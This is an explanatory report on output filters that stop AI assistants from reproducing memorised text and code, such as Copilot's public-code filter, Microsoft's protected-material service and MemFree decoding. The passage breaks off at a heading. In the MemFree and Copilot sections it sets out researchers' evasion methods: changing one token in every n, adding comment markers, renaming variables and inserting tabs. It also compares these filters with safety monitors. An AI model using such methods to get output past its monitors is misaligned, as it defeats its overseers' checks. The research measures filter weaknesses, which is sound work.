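# Deployed filters that block copied text and code, and what their failures show about monitoring AI outputs for dangerous content

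## Why AI products check their output for copied text

An output filter is a program that checks what an AI model has written before the user sees it, and can block or cut it. Several AI products use output filters to catch copied material. These filters compare the model's output with an index, a stored collection of existing text or code, and hold back passages that match too closely. The best-documented example is the one in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Its filter can discard suggestions that match public code on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code.

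Companies have legal reasons to want a filter that blocks copied text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright, and a growing number of them concern what the models write. AI developers also run output monitors, which judge whether a model's output is safe, to stop answers that would help someone build a weapon. A copy filter is similar to those monitors but simpler, and its failures are much easier to measure.

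### How a model comes to repeat its training data

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, for which the most likely token after "once upon a" is "time". The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well.

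This procedure can copy a passage without looking up a stored document if training has made each token of the passage very likely, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model assigns 0.99 to each token of a 50-token passage, it will complete the passage about 60% of the time once it has started. At 0.5 per token, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion. A long word-for-word copy is therefore very hard to explain as luck.

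Researchers call the underlying property memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Lemley and Cooper stress that "memorisation" is a technical term and doesn't imply remembering in the human sense. Because sampling is usually random, the same prompt may produce a memorised passage one time and not the next, which makes memorisation easy to underestimate. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite measurements on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and the Enron dataset, which was part of its training data. Researchers could extract 1.3% of the text verbatim when the procedure always chose the most probable token. When they allowed for random sampling, the worst-case rate was 9.04%.

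Repetition in the training data explains much of why models memorise some passages and not others. In one comparison that Cooper and Grimmelmann report, memorisation fell from around 1% to 0.1% when researchers removed duplicates from the training data of a 1.5-billion-weight model. Larger models also tend to memorise more than smaller ones in the same family.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the causes of memorisation by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into training data, randomly assigning each to appear between zero and 256 times. They trained models of two sizes on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so models memorised a single appearance better when the corpus was smaller. Models could also forget a text if it stopped appearing later in training.

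Models can also memorise text that occurs only a few times in their training data. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) calls this "recollection" and distinguishes it from "recitation", the memorisation of very frequent sequences. A developer who removes every duplicate should therefore still expect the finished model to have memorised some text.

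A model regurgitates when it reproduces its training data, whether or not the user wanted it to. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets a model to do this, with ordinary or adversarial prompts. Litigants have argued over the difference. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 with examples in which ChatGPT, given the opening of a Times article, continued it almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, and called regurgitation a "rare bug". Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that even a determined user can extract only what the model has memorised. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary users encounter such copies.

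*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared chatbots' answers to everyday requests with public web text. The answers routinely contained snippets from the web, and in the most extreme cases nearly all of an answer matched existing pages, often several at once. The study used web text as a substitute for the models' undisclosed training data, so a match does not prove that the model had memorised the passage. Still, a filter against copying is useful even when nobody is trying to extract training data.

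### Where the filter sits

A developer can try to prevent copying by checking the prompt before the model runs or by training the model to refuse. An output filter checks the text after the model has produced it. In *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, Salva describes Copilot's proxy server, which sits between the programmer's editor and the model. The server first tests the prompt for abusive language, irrelevance and attempts to trick the model. If the prompt passes, the model produces suggestions, and the server tests them for abusive or irrelevant content, obvious bugs and security holes, and identifiers such as email addresses. An optional last test checks for matches with public code. If a suggestion matches, Copilot discards it and moves to the next one in the queue.

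A prompt check examines only the request, and a request that leads to copying can look like any other. Copilot once suggested starting an empty file with the text of a well-known software licence, which no check on the empty file could have predicted. Cooper and Grimmelmann call trained refusal fairly brittle, because researchers have found prompts that overcame ChatGPT's training and made it output memorised text. An output filter has the advantage of checking the text that the user is about to receive.

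An output filter does not change the model, however, so the memorised passage stays in the weights. *Position* (2026), a paper on methods that developers loosely call "machine unlearning", classes run-time filtering as control over the system, not as removal of learned information. The user still gets the passage if the same model runs in another product without the filter, or if the copy appears in a form that the filter does not recognise.

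### How Copilot got its filter

The idea of checking output for copied text came from measuring how often GitHub Copilot quoted existing code. Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work during its early development, and a machine-learning engineer at GitHub went through the records to look for quoted code. GitHub (2021) published the result on 30 June 2021 as *GitHub Copilot research recitation*. The data covered 453,780 Python code suggestions over 396 "user weeks", each a calendar week in which one person actively used Copilot on Python code.

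The engineer first ran an automatic search for overlaps with the training data. The search treated punctuation marks as words, ignored spaces and line breaks, and kept only overlaps of at least 60 such words, or about six lines of code. It found 473 suggestions. Removing near-repeats left 185, which the engineer sorted by hand. The engineer did not regard 144 of these as quotations, because they were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or code that almost anyone would write the same way. The engineer counted the other 41 as recitations, which comes to one every ten user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13.

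All 41 recited passages appeared in at least ten different files of public code, and 35 of them appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot offered the GNU General Public License, a software licence, for an empty file, and that licence had appeared more than 700,000 times in training. Recitations clustered at the start of files, where Copilot had little of the programmer's own work to build on.

These figures cover only GitHub and Microsoft developers writing Python, and the count of users included people who worked on Python part-time. Distinguishing a quotation from conventional code required judgement, so GitHub released the dataset for others to sort differently. A more serious problem for estimating a total is that the search counted only the copies it could detect, and GitHub conceded that some copies with an obvious source would be hard for the tool to find.

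Two days after the study appeared, the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a demonstration that raised more public awareness than the study's statistics. Copilot had produced a notorious piece of code from the 1999 video game Quake III, which uses tricks to do a simple calculation quickly but imprecisely. Wired's *GitHub's Commercial AI Tool Was Built From Open Source Code* (2021) opened with this example. The Australian Computer Society's *GitHub's new AI tool can write code for you* reproduces Ronacher's complaint that Copilot had also attached the wrong licence. A programmer who accepted the suggestion would have ended up with copied code and a false statement of the terms for using it.

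Copilot did not yet have a filter for public code, but an early version contained a cruder filter. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a coded list of 1,170 words that stopped Copilot from responding to a prompt or showing a suggestion. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal" as well as offensive terms. Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words", but at least one of these words has an innocent use in code, such as in a list of countries.

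By Copilot's general release in June 2022, the Free Software Foundation had already called the product "unacceptable" because of its reliance on open-source training data (SiliconANGLE, 2022). That month, Copilot gained an option to block suggestions of about 150 characters or more that matched public code. The 2021 study had instead proposed that Copilot tell programmers where a passage came from, so that they could credit the source or decide not to use it.

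GitHub accepted that idea within months. In *Preview*, a post announcing plans for 2023, the company conceded that blocking did not suit every case. Its example was a line that starts programs built with React, a popular toolkit for web pages. The line appears word for word in thousands of files because it is the conventional way to start such a program. Blocking it protects nobody and deprives the programmer of a correct suggestion. In August 2023 GitHub began a private beta that listed the repositories containing a match, along with their licences, and let programmers choose between seeing matches and blocking them. The company made this generally available around 1 October 2024, the date of its Japanese announcement (GitHub, 2024).

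Earlier documents are a better guide to the history of Copilot's filter than GitHub's English announcement, which says that Copilot has always had a filter for public code. According to the 2021 study, the search was not yet part of the product, and a later GitHub post dates the blocking option to June 2022.

GitHub has since replaced blocking with showing sources in one part of the product. Its *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the coding agent, which works through programming tasks on its own in the background, highlights matches in its logs but does not block them, even for customers who have set the policy to "Block".

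### Misses and false alarms

A filter misses when it lets a bad output pass, and it raises a false alarm when it blocks or flags an acceptable one. The 2021 study provides partial data on these errors if we treat its search tool as a filter and recitations as the outputs to stop. GitHub estimated that roughly 17% of everything the tool flagged, including repeats, was real recitation. The following table applies that estimate to the 473 flagged suggestions.

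| | Recitation | Acceptable suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags it** | Correct catch: about 80 | False alarm: about 390 |
| **Tool lets it pass** | Miss: number unknown | Correct pass: number unknown |

The tool flagged only about one suggestion in a thousand, but it raised nearly five false alarms for every correct catch. Recitation was so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary code produced more false alarms than there were recitations to catch. Any monitor that looks for something rare, such as dangerous requests, in a large volume of harmless text faces the same problem.

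The bottom row totals 453,307 suggestions, which can't be divided using the study's data. Nobody checked by hand what the tool had let through. For copied text, though, misses can be measured. A tester can pick a passage that is certainly in the index, get the model to reproduce it, and see whether the filter responds. Because the tester has the original, a computer can compare the two texts character by character, and anyone else can repeat the comparison.

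Dangerous content can rarely be checked this way. No index lists every text that would help someone make a weapon, and two answers with no sentence in common may be equally useful to the person asking. Judging whether an answer gives real help takes expertise, and nobody can check that judgment by trying the instructions. When a test finds that a safety monitor missed few harmful answers, the result depends on the person or system that graded the answers.

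Even for copied text, an exact test has limits. A computer can determine whether two passages are identical, but the 144 cases that the GitHub engineer set aside show that identical code may be acceptable. Judgement is also needed when a copy differs slightly from its source. Lemley and Cooper point out that copyright infringement does not require identical duplication, and that models can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works that nobody can extract word for word.

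Not every failure of a copy filter carries over to a safety monitor. A program that compares strings of characters may miss a copied passage when a few words change, while a classifier trained on examples of harmful text might still detect the harmful meaning after a similar change. Other failures depend less on the method of comparison. For instance, a monitor that checks one output at a time cannot check what a user assembles from several, whether it matches strings or uses a trained classifier.

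## How the deployed filters find a match, and where they do not look

GitHub's documentation describes a small test that lets programmers see Copilot's matching in action. They create an empty JavaScript file and type the first line of a function called fizzBuzz. FizzBuzz is a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and prints "Fizz" in place of multiples of three and "Buzz" in place of multiples of five. So many people have published solutions that Copilot's completion will typically match some of them.

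### One suggestion, step by step

The public-code check, the last of the proxy server's tests, begins with normalisation, which means removing differences such as spacing before comparing two texts. Salva explains that the filter removes all whitespace. If one programmer indents a FizzBuzz loop with tabs and another indents the same loop with four spaces, the two versions become the same string.

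Copilot's filter compares a string of code with an index of public code on GitHub if the string is longer than about 150 characters. If the programmer has chosen to block matches, Copilot skips a matching suggestion and shows a different version of the function, or none.

If the programmer allows matches, Copilot shows the suggestion and records where else the code exists. In one of GitHub's sample logs, a FizzBuzz suggestion matches two files. GitHub found no licence for the first, and the second is under the GNU General Public License, which obliges anyone who distributes the code to share their source. The two files have quite different legal implications, but the log doesn't show which one, if either, the model learned from. GitHub also found that the repositories containing a match are often under several licences, which sometimes conflict.

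Allowing matches also changes when the check takes place. For inline suggestions, which appear in the editor as someone types, GitHub reports matches only for suggestions that the programmer accepts. Microsoft (2025) adds that, in its Visual Studio editor, the check skips completions that the programmer has modified or dismissed. Only the blocking option checks inline suggestions before the programmer sees them, so only that option is an output filter in the strict sense for these suggestions.

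### Why the filter reads the surrounding code

Many inline suggestions are only a line or two long. A filter that ignored everything under 150 characters would never check them, even if a programmer used them to build an entire copied function one line at a time.

The version that GitHub announced in August 2023 partly addresses this problem by checking each suggestion together with about 150 characters of surrounding code. Suppose a programmer has typed the first 120 characters of a well-known function and Copilot offers the next 40. The suggestion alone is far below the match threshold, the shortest overlap that counts as a copy. But together with the typed code it is 160 characters long, and the filter can find that in the index.

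The surrounding code helps the filter only if it also matches the published function. If the 120 characters the programmer has typed use different variable names, they will probably match nothing, and the 40 new characters are too few to count as a match on their own.

### A budget of 10 to 20 milliseconds

Copilot has to check each suggestion while someone is typing, so GitHub allows the search only 10 to 20 milliseconds. The index covers billions of files. A program that opened one billion files one at a time would have at most 20 trillionths of a second for each, less than one tick of a processor's clock.

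The usual way to check text against a large collection is to index the collection in advance. A program cuts every file into short overlapping pieces and computes a fingerprint for each piece, which is a number derived from its characters. It stores the fingerprints in a table where it can find any entry without scanning the others. To check a new text, the program computes its fingerprints the same way and looks them up, which takes about as long with a billion files as with a thousand. A Bloom filter is a compact version of such a table that records only whether an entry is present. Copilot's index must hold more, because Copilot can list the files and licences behind a match.

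GitHub has not confirmed that its search works like this, though the time limit leaves few alternatives. Changing one character changes the fingerprint of every piece that contains it, so a simple lookup does not match even a slightly altered piece. Methods that measure how similar two texts are need more computation, which is more practical in a chat product, where people expect to wait a few seconds, than in an editor that completes code between keystrokes.

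### What GitHub has not published

GitHub's descriptions of the filter differ in ways that affect what it would catch. The option GitHub launched in June 2022 had a threshold of 150 characters. Salva writes in *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot* that the filter blocks a suggestion containing 65 or more matching lexemes, which he equates with about 150 characters. A lexeme is the smallest meaningful unit of code, such as a name, a number, an operator or a bracket. On its settings page, GitHub says it checks a suggestion together with the surrounding code and hides "a near match" as well as a match.

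A passage can be over one of the two thresholds, 65 lexemes and 150 characters, and under the other, and GitHub has not explained which one determines a match. The two are equal only if lexemes average 2.3 characters each. The loop opening `for (let i = 0; i < n; i++) {` has 15 lexemes in 20 characters, not counting spaces. At that rate, 65 lexemes take up fewer than 90 characters. In code with long descriptive names, they could take up several hundred.

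It matters even more whether the filter compares the whole suggestion or searches for copied stretches inside it. If the middle 200 characters of a 400-character suggestion were copied from a public file, a filter that looked up the whole suggestion would find nothing, while one that looked for 65 matching lexemes in a row would block it. GitHub's sample log for a chat answer supports the second possibility. It lists two matches for a single FizzBuzz answer, and they begin and end at different points in the loop, so the program must have searched within the answer.

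The same sample does not show whether the 150 characters include spaces. One of the two matches is six lines long, with roughly 165 characters if spaces count and 89 if they don't. This passage would be too short to report if GitHub stripped whitespace before applying the threshold, but the log may show only part of the match. If spaces don't count, a copy of heavily indented code could be nearly twice as long and still get through.

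GitHub also doesn't define "near match". The phrase may mean only that the filter ignores whitespace, or it may mean that the filter tolerates a few changed lexemes. GitHub has not explained how the filter treats comments or renamed variables, stated the date of the current index, or published the share of known copies that the filter misses. Salva writes that with the filter on, developers "should only receive unique suggestions with no match in the public corpus". That can't be literally true of any filter with a threshold, since such a filter is designed to let short enough copies through.

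### Microsoft's limits for different kinds of text

Microsoft sells a similar check to developers who build products on other models. Its protected-material service, part of the Azure AI Content Safety suite for examining text, looks for copied text and code. In 2024, GitHub and Microsoft made Copilot's code-referencing technology available through the service.

Microsoft's service reports matches, and the developer decides what to do about them. The developer's program sends the service a model's output. Under Microsoft's specification, the reply shows whether the service detected protected material. For code, the reply also lists licences and the addresses of matching files. The developer can then block the output, ask the model for another version, show the sources or do nothing, so a product can use the service and still show users every copy it detects.

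Microsoft's example for the code service is a beginner's program written with Pygame, a toolkit for making games in Python. The example puts the whole program on one line. Python uses line breaks and indentation to mark a program's structure, so this version would not run, yet the sample reply lists five repositories with matching code. The service apparently ignores spacing, as Copilot's filter does.

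For ordinary text, Microsoft sets separate limits for four categories and applies all of them in every check. More than 11 words from a song's lyrics count as protected material. For news articles the limit is 200 characters, whether the output repeats the article verbatim or is "substantially similar" to a block of it. "Selected web content" has the same limit. For recipes the limit is 40 characters, but it covers only the creative parts, such as a personal story about the dish, an inventive name or an elaborate description of a step. Lists of ingredients and basic cooking instructions are acceptable.

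Microsoft gives no reasons for these numbers, but they roughly suit the length of the works. A passage of 200 characters is about 35 words, which is a small part of most news articles but could be a whole verse of a song. An 11-word limit catches much shorter quotations, including some that a reviewer might use to discuss a song.

Some of these rules require more than comparing strings, such as judging whether a cooking instruction is basic or creative, or whether two paragraphs are substantially similar. Microsoft also lists advice on getting round a paywall as harmful, which an index of articles could not detect. Either part of the service is a trained classifier, or Microsoft's list describes a policy that the program only approximates. Without a published method or error rate, developers can learn from the limits only what the service is meant to catch.

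### Google's stop signal and Amazon's reference log

Google builds its check into the programming interface for Gemini, its family of AI models. Every response includes a "finish reason", a code for why the model stopped writing. The usual value is STOP, while RECITATION means that the model stopped because the content "may be a recitation from a source", according to Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, which also lists an equivalent value for images. An earlier version of Google's documentation described such responses as flagged for "unauthorized citations", which suggests a judgement about permission as well as resemblance.

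When a content filter blocks a Gemini response, the developer receives a finish reason and no content. The same interface can return citations, each with the start and end of the passage and the source's address, title, licence and publication date. In these documents, Google does not give a match threshold, describe the index, or explain when a matching passage leads to a citation and when it blocks the response.

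Google's *Troubleshooting guide* advises developers to respond to the stop by making the prompt as unique as possible and raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of tokens more random. Both changes steer the model away from its most probable continuation, where a memorised passage would be, but leave the check itself unchanged. The developer may then get original text, or the same passage with enough words altered to pass.

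Under a separate policy, Google's programming assistant cites a web page or code repository when it "directly quotes at length" from one, according to Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works*. A setting in the VS Code editor stops the assistant from suggesting code that matches the sources it would cite. Google gives no numerical threshold for "at length".

Amazon's approach is closest to Copilot's option to show sources. Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), logs suggestions that resemble publicly available code. In Visual Studio, for example, the log shows the licence, the source and the code fragment concerned. The feature is on by default in most editors, according to AWS's *Using code references*.

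The VS Code checkbox that controls it, "Show Code With References", is easy to misread. Clearing the box hides the matching suggestions as well as the notes about where they came from, so turning the feature off is the stricter choice. An administrator can exclude matching suggestions for a whole organisation, and developers cannot override that setting. In Lambda, an AWS service for running small programs, Amazon Q cannot display references and always omits suggestions that would need them.

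Users of Kiro, a newer coding tool from Amazon, must tick a box before it may "generate code with references", according to Kiro's *Code references* page, last updated in August 2026. Kiro therefore appears to withhold matching code by default, whereas Q Developer shows it unless users opt out.

AWS describes a reference as information about the source that Amazon Q "used to generate a recommendation". Comparing texts cannot establish that the model learned from a particular file, because the same code may exist in several files under different licences, as in the FizzBuzz log. Amazon refers to code that is "similar" to public code, but does not specify how it measures similarity, how long a match must be or what it searches.

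The table sets the products side by side. "Not given" means that the company's documentation discussed here does not supply the detail.

| Product | What it compares | Match threshold | Index | Action on a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot inline suggestions | Suggestion and nearby code, ignoring whitespace | About 150 characters, or 65 lexemes | Public GitHub repositories, refreshed every few months | Blocks the suggestion, or lists sources once the user accepts it |
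| Copilot cloud agent | Code that the agent generates | Not given | Public GitHub repositories | Logs the match without blocking |
| Microsoft protected material, text | Output that a developer submits | Lyrics 11 words; news and selected web content 200 characters; creative parts of recipes 40 characters | Four categories of text; full contents not given | Reports the match to the developer |
| Microsoft protected material, code | Output that a developer submits | Not given | GitHub code up to 6 April 2023 | Reports the match, with licences and sources |
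| Gemini programming interface | Model response | Not given | Not given | Stops the response, or adds a citation |
| Gemini Code Assist | Answers and code | Quotation "at length" | Web pages and open-source code; extent not given | Cites the source; can withhold code in VS Code |
| Amazon Q Developer | Code suggestion | Not given | Publicly available code; extent not given | Shows and logs the source by default; can withhold the code |
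| Kiro | Code suggestion | Not given | Publicly available code; extent not given | Appears to withhold the code by default; can show and log it |

### What the indexes leave out

A filter can match only what is in its index, however well it compares texts. Copilot's search does not cover private GitHub repositories or any code outside GitHub. The models behind Copilot were trained on a wider range of material. Salva describes it as text and source code from publicly available sources, including public repositories. If a model has memorised a function from a programming website and nobody has put that function on GitHub, the filter will let it through regardless of length.

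This gap is probably smaller in practice than it sounds, because the widely copied code that models memorise best is likely to be on GitHub somewhere. The passages left exposed are those that appeared only a few times in the training data. Models output these less often, but their owners may care more about the copying, since a passage with one source is much easier to attribute than widely copied code such as FizzBuzz.

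GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so recent code may be missing. This delay matters little for regurgitation, because a model can't have memorised code written after its training ended. GitHub warns that the index may also lack code from repositories that their owners deleted before GitHub built it. This gap matters more, because a model trained before the deletion may still be able to reproduce the code. An owner who takes down a repository, perhaps because it should never have been public, may therefore also remove its code from the filter that would have blocked copies. The search also sometimes reports a match with a file that someone has since moved or deleted.

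Microsoft's code index has a far larger gap. It ends on 6 April 2023, and Microsoft warns that the service will not detect code added to GitHub after that date. The index was already about 18 months old when GitHub and Microsoft announced the service's general availability, and by December 2026 it was more than three and a half years old. Here the missing code does matter for regurgitation, because developers can use the service to check models trained long after April 2023, which may have memorised code from years the index does not cover.

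The text service also covers less than its labels suggest. "Selected web content" means a single health information website, webmd.com. None of the four categories covers books or academic papers. Yet Microsoft's example uses include an online-learning company that wants to keep passages from textbooks and academic papers out of its materials, and a marketing agency worried about excerpts from books. A company that relied on those examples could believe it was protected against copying that the categories don't cover.

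### Copilot products that do not block

Even for code in the index, Copilot's filter blocks a match only if someone has chosen the Block setting. Individual subscribers choose for themselves, while people who use Copilot through an employer get the employer's choice. GitHub says the setting works "in most" Copilot products; the exceptions include its agents.

At first, duplicate detection did not apply to the coding agent, as a Microsoft employee who posts as jorgebalderas noted in *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* in November 2025. In February 2026, GitHub announced a change that added detection but did not block matches.

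GitHub's current documentation, which calls the product the Copilot cloud agent, still describes that limit. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents says that the cloud agent may generate code that matches or nearly matches public code even when the policy is "Block", and that the matches then appear in the session logs. GitHub's list of supported policies also says that two products support the setting only in "annotate mode".

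The card also warns that two other products, Copilot CLI and Spark, may output matching code despite the Block policy. Copilot CLI works from a text-based command line, and the card mentions no log of its matches. Spark builds complete web applications from a written description, and GitHub states that it will not provide references to the original source. GitHub has also built a desktop application and a toolkit for outside developers on top of Copilot CLI. It says that both inherit the CLI's model limitations, so the warning probably applies to them too.

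The cloud agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before adding it to the project. Each set of changes links to the session log, and a reviewer who opens the log can remove copied code before accepting the change. This protection works only if a reviewer checks the log, whereas blocking a suggestion requires no action from anyone.

Agents may also produce matches more often than inline suggestions do. GitHub reports matches in less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions, but they cluster in empty or nearly empty files, as recitations did in the 2021 study. GitHub recommends the cloud agent and Copilot CLI for prototyping new projects, and a new Spark application starts with no code. But an agent with a detailed task description has more context than a model completing a blank file, which may make matches less likely. GitHub has not published match rates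 for its agents, so the size of any difference is unknown.

GitHub has not explained why its agents cannot block either. One likely obstacle is that an agent writes a file, runs it, and then writes more code that relies on it. Removing a matching passage halfway through could break the later code, and the agent would have to write a replacement and test the program again. Copilot can easily replace an inline suggestion with the next one in the queue because nothing depends on the suggestion yet.

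## Reworded copies that no longer match

A filter can work as designed and still let copied text through, because a copy with a few changed words may not match anything in the index. A few months after Copilot gained its blocking option, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022; final version 2023) documented this weakness in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. GitHub had not published the filter's algorithm, so the researchers built a stricter filter of their own. It stopped almost all word-for-word copying, but the models still produced passages that a reader would recognise as copies.

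### MemFree, a filter that checks every token

Copilot's filter checks each suggestion once it is complete and discards it if it matches. Ippolito and colleagues call this "retroactive censoring". A model may assign a memorised passage such high probability that it produces the same passage on every attempt, leaving the user with no suggestion. The researchers' alternative, MemFree decoding, intervenes while the model is still generating text.

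MemFree compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The main experiments used runs of ten. Each time the model proposes a token, MemFree joins it to the previous nine and looks up the resulting 10-gram in an index of the training data. If the 10-gram is there, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses again from the remaining tokens. Otherwise, the token stays. MemFree only needs to check the newest 10-gram because the earlier ones have already passed.

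In one published example, a model had written "The California Department of Fish and". Its first choice for the next token was "Wildlife", which MemFree removed because it would have completed an indexed 10-gram. MemFree also removed the second choice, "Game". The third choice, "Wild", passed, and the model then added "ife". The result was "Department of Fish and Wildife", a new string of characters that any reader would take for a typing error.

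### Fitting the training data into a Bloom filter

The researchers took their 10-grams from the Pile, a public training dataset of about 800 gigabytes, and stored them in a Bloom filter.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a 10-gram, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up a 10-gram, the program computes its positions the same way. If any of those bits is zero, the 10-gram is certainly not in the index. If all are one, it is probably in the index, but other entries may have set the same bits. A Bloom filter therefore never misses an entry, but it sometimes gives a false positive by reporting a 10-gram that isn't in the index.

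A larger filter produces fewer false positives. To store N distinct 10-grams with a false-positive rate of p, the filter needs this many bits:

m = −N ln p / (ln 2)²

Solving for the rate gives:

p = e^(−(m/N)(ln 2)²)

The false-positive rate depends only on m/N, the number of bits per entry, and not on the length of each entry. At 9.6 bits per entry it is 1%, about the rate in the experiments, and each additional 4.8 bits per entry divides it by ten. The best number of hash functions is (m/N) ln 2, which rounds up to seven at 9.6 bits per entry. One processor core ran 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live use.

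The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes. Storing every 10-gram in the Pile would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, but the researchers included only those that occurred at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. If both sizes assume the same false-positive rate, the index left out about 96% of the distinct 10-grams. MemFree's guarantee covers only indexed 10-grams, so a model could still copy a rare passage word for word.

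A false positive does less harm in MemFree than in Copilot, since the model only has to choose another word. But the index contains many ordinary phrases. The researchers checked the reference answers to standard language tests and found a blocked 10-gram in 88.6% of the summaries of US legislation. Many of these 10-grams were the names of laws, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974.

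### Five changes in fifty tokens

Suppose a model reproduces a memorised passage of 50 tokens but replaces every tenth token with another word. The passage contains 41 runs of ten consecutive tokens (10-grams), and each includes one replaced token. No 10-gram matches the original, although 45 of the 50 tokens are unchanged.

The same approach defeats any filter that only blocks text with n matching tokens in a row. Changing one token in every n is enough, so the larger n is, the closer a copy can be to the original and still get through. If Copilot's filter requires 65 matching lexemes in a row, changing one in every 65 would get past it and leave more than 98% of the code intact.

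MemFree tends to cause this pattern itself. It rejects the token that would complete a match, and the model can then return to the memorised passage for up to nine more tokens. Most outputs in a sample of 6,000, each 50 tokens long, needed fewer than five changes.

A shorter n-gram forces more frequent changes, but *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) tested MemFree with runs of 6, 12 and 24 tokens and found it ineffective against near-duplicates at every length. Researchers still use MemFree as a baseline, and *Anchored Decoding* (2026) includes versions with runs as short as three tokens.

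### What GPT-Neo wrote with the filter on

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on four GPT-Neo models, which are open models trained on the Pile and have between 125 million and 6 billion weights. They took 30,000 passages from the training data, with heavily repeated passages as well represented as rarer ones. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the real continuation.

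The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations word for word without a filter, but only four with MemFree. All four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so the index did not include them.

This 3,000-fold reduction overstates MemFree's protection, because one changed token is enough to stop a continuation from counting as verbatim. The researchers therefore also measured similarity with BLEU, a score originally developed to assess machine translation. BLEU calculates what share of an output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in a reference text, and combines the four shares into a score between 0 and 1. They counted a continuation as approximately memorised if it scored above 0.75.

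The passage with five replaced tokens just qualifies as a copy under that threshold, if each token counts as a word and none repeats. The four shares are then 90%, 82%, 73% and 64%, and their geometric mean is 0.76.

With MemFree on, the average similarity score stayed around 0.6 at every model size, whereas without it larger models came closer to the original text. MemFree clearly reduced copying, but some outputs still scored above 0.9. Most of these were repetitive text or lists of numbers, which few people would mind a model copying. In 0.16% of cases, MemFree raised the score by more than 0.1, apparently because rejecting one token led the model back to the source. MemFree was slightly less effective on Pythia, another family of models trained on the Pile.

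By the same measure, earlier studies appear to have undercounted memorisation. With no filter in place, counting continuations that scored above 0.75, instead of only exact matches, as much as doubled the number of passages classed as memorised.

That estimate depends on a threshold of 0.75, which the researchers chose by reading examples. Every example they read above it looked like clear memorisation, but so did some below it, and they warned that human judges might not agree on every case. A sixth replacement in the 50-token passage would lower its score to about 0.71, so it would no longer count as a copy even though 88% of the tokens remain. BLEU also weights all words equally, so replacing "the" lowers the score as much as replacing the main character's name. A faithful translation into another language would score close to zero.

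### Copilot with blocking switched on

The researchers also tested Copilot itself, with its setting to block public code switched on. They used the Quake III function that Ronacher had made famous in 2021. When they typed the function's original opening lines, Copilot stopped without completing it.

Small changes to the prompt were enough to get the rest. In one test, the researchers put a # before each line, which is how Python marks a comment. The function is written in C, where # doesn't mark a comment, but Copilot still produced the whole algorithm, with a # on every line. In another test, they gave the variables French names, such as "nombre" for "number", and Copilot completed the function using those names. Spanish names worked too, as did adding an underscore to a variable's name. The researchers got similar results with a textbook sorting routine.

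These results are expected from a filter that looks for long unbroken matches. Most lines of the Quake function are under 40 characters, so a # at the start of each line interrupts a match well before it reaches Copilot's threshold. The renamed variables interrupt matches almost as often.

GitHub said in 2022 that the filter would catch near matches, but it did not recognise this function with its variables renamed. In the same description, GitHub also claimed to check the surrounding code, well before it announced the new version in August 2023.

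Copilot sometimes altered a copy without any such prompting. When the researchers gave it widely repeated text from the Pile, it continued a software licence with stray capital letters and a garbled word. In another case it made small errors in a list of imported code. In a third, only the spacing changed. The researchers suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces, and they found that adding tabs to the Quake function also got it past the filter. GitHub's account of the filter as ignoring whitespace was therefore probably incomplete.

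The tests show that the filter could fail under ordinary-looking changes, but they don't measure how often it would. They also describe Copilot as it was in 2022. The researchers shared their paper with GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it, and GitHub has since changed both the filter and the models.

### Speeches and licences in capital letters

Ippolito and colleagues tested whether models for ordinary text could also copy in a changed style, using two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of Google's PaLM. They chose texts that the models had probably memorised, including software licences, famous speeches, song lyrics and the openings of novels. Each prompt contained the first 100 words of a text, which were unchanged, had every space doubled, or were put in lower case or capitals.

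The newer GPT-3 model closely reproduced the continuations of 30 out of 42 licences when the prompts were unchanged, 25 when the prompts had doubled spaces, 25 when they were in lower case and 13 when they were in capitals. For 100 famous speeches, the numbers in the same order were 12, 6, 11 and 3. The changes reduced copying more in the older version, which reproduced 23 licences from unchanged prompts but only one from prompts in capitals.

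A strict comparison of characters would have missed the restyled copies, but they are the easiest kind to catch. A filter can normalise the text before comparing it, by converting it to lower case and removing the spaces. The Quake tests are stronger evidence against normalisation as a general solution, because undoing a change of variable names requires some analysis of the code.

### Tim Davis and the sparse matrix code

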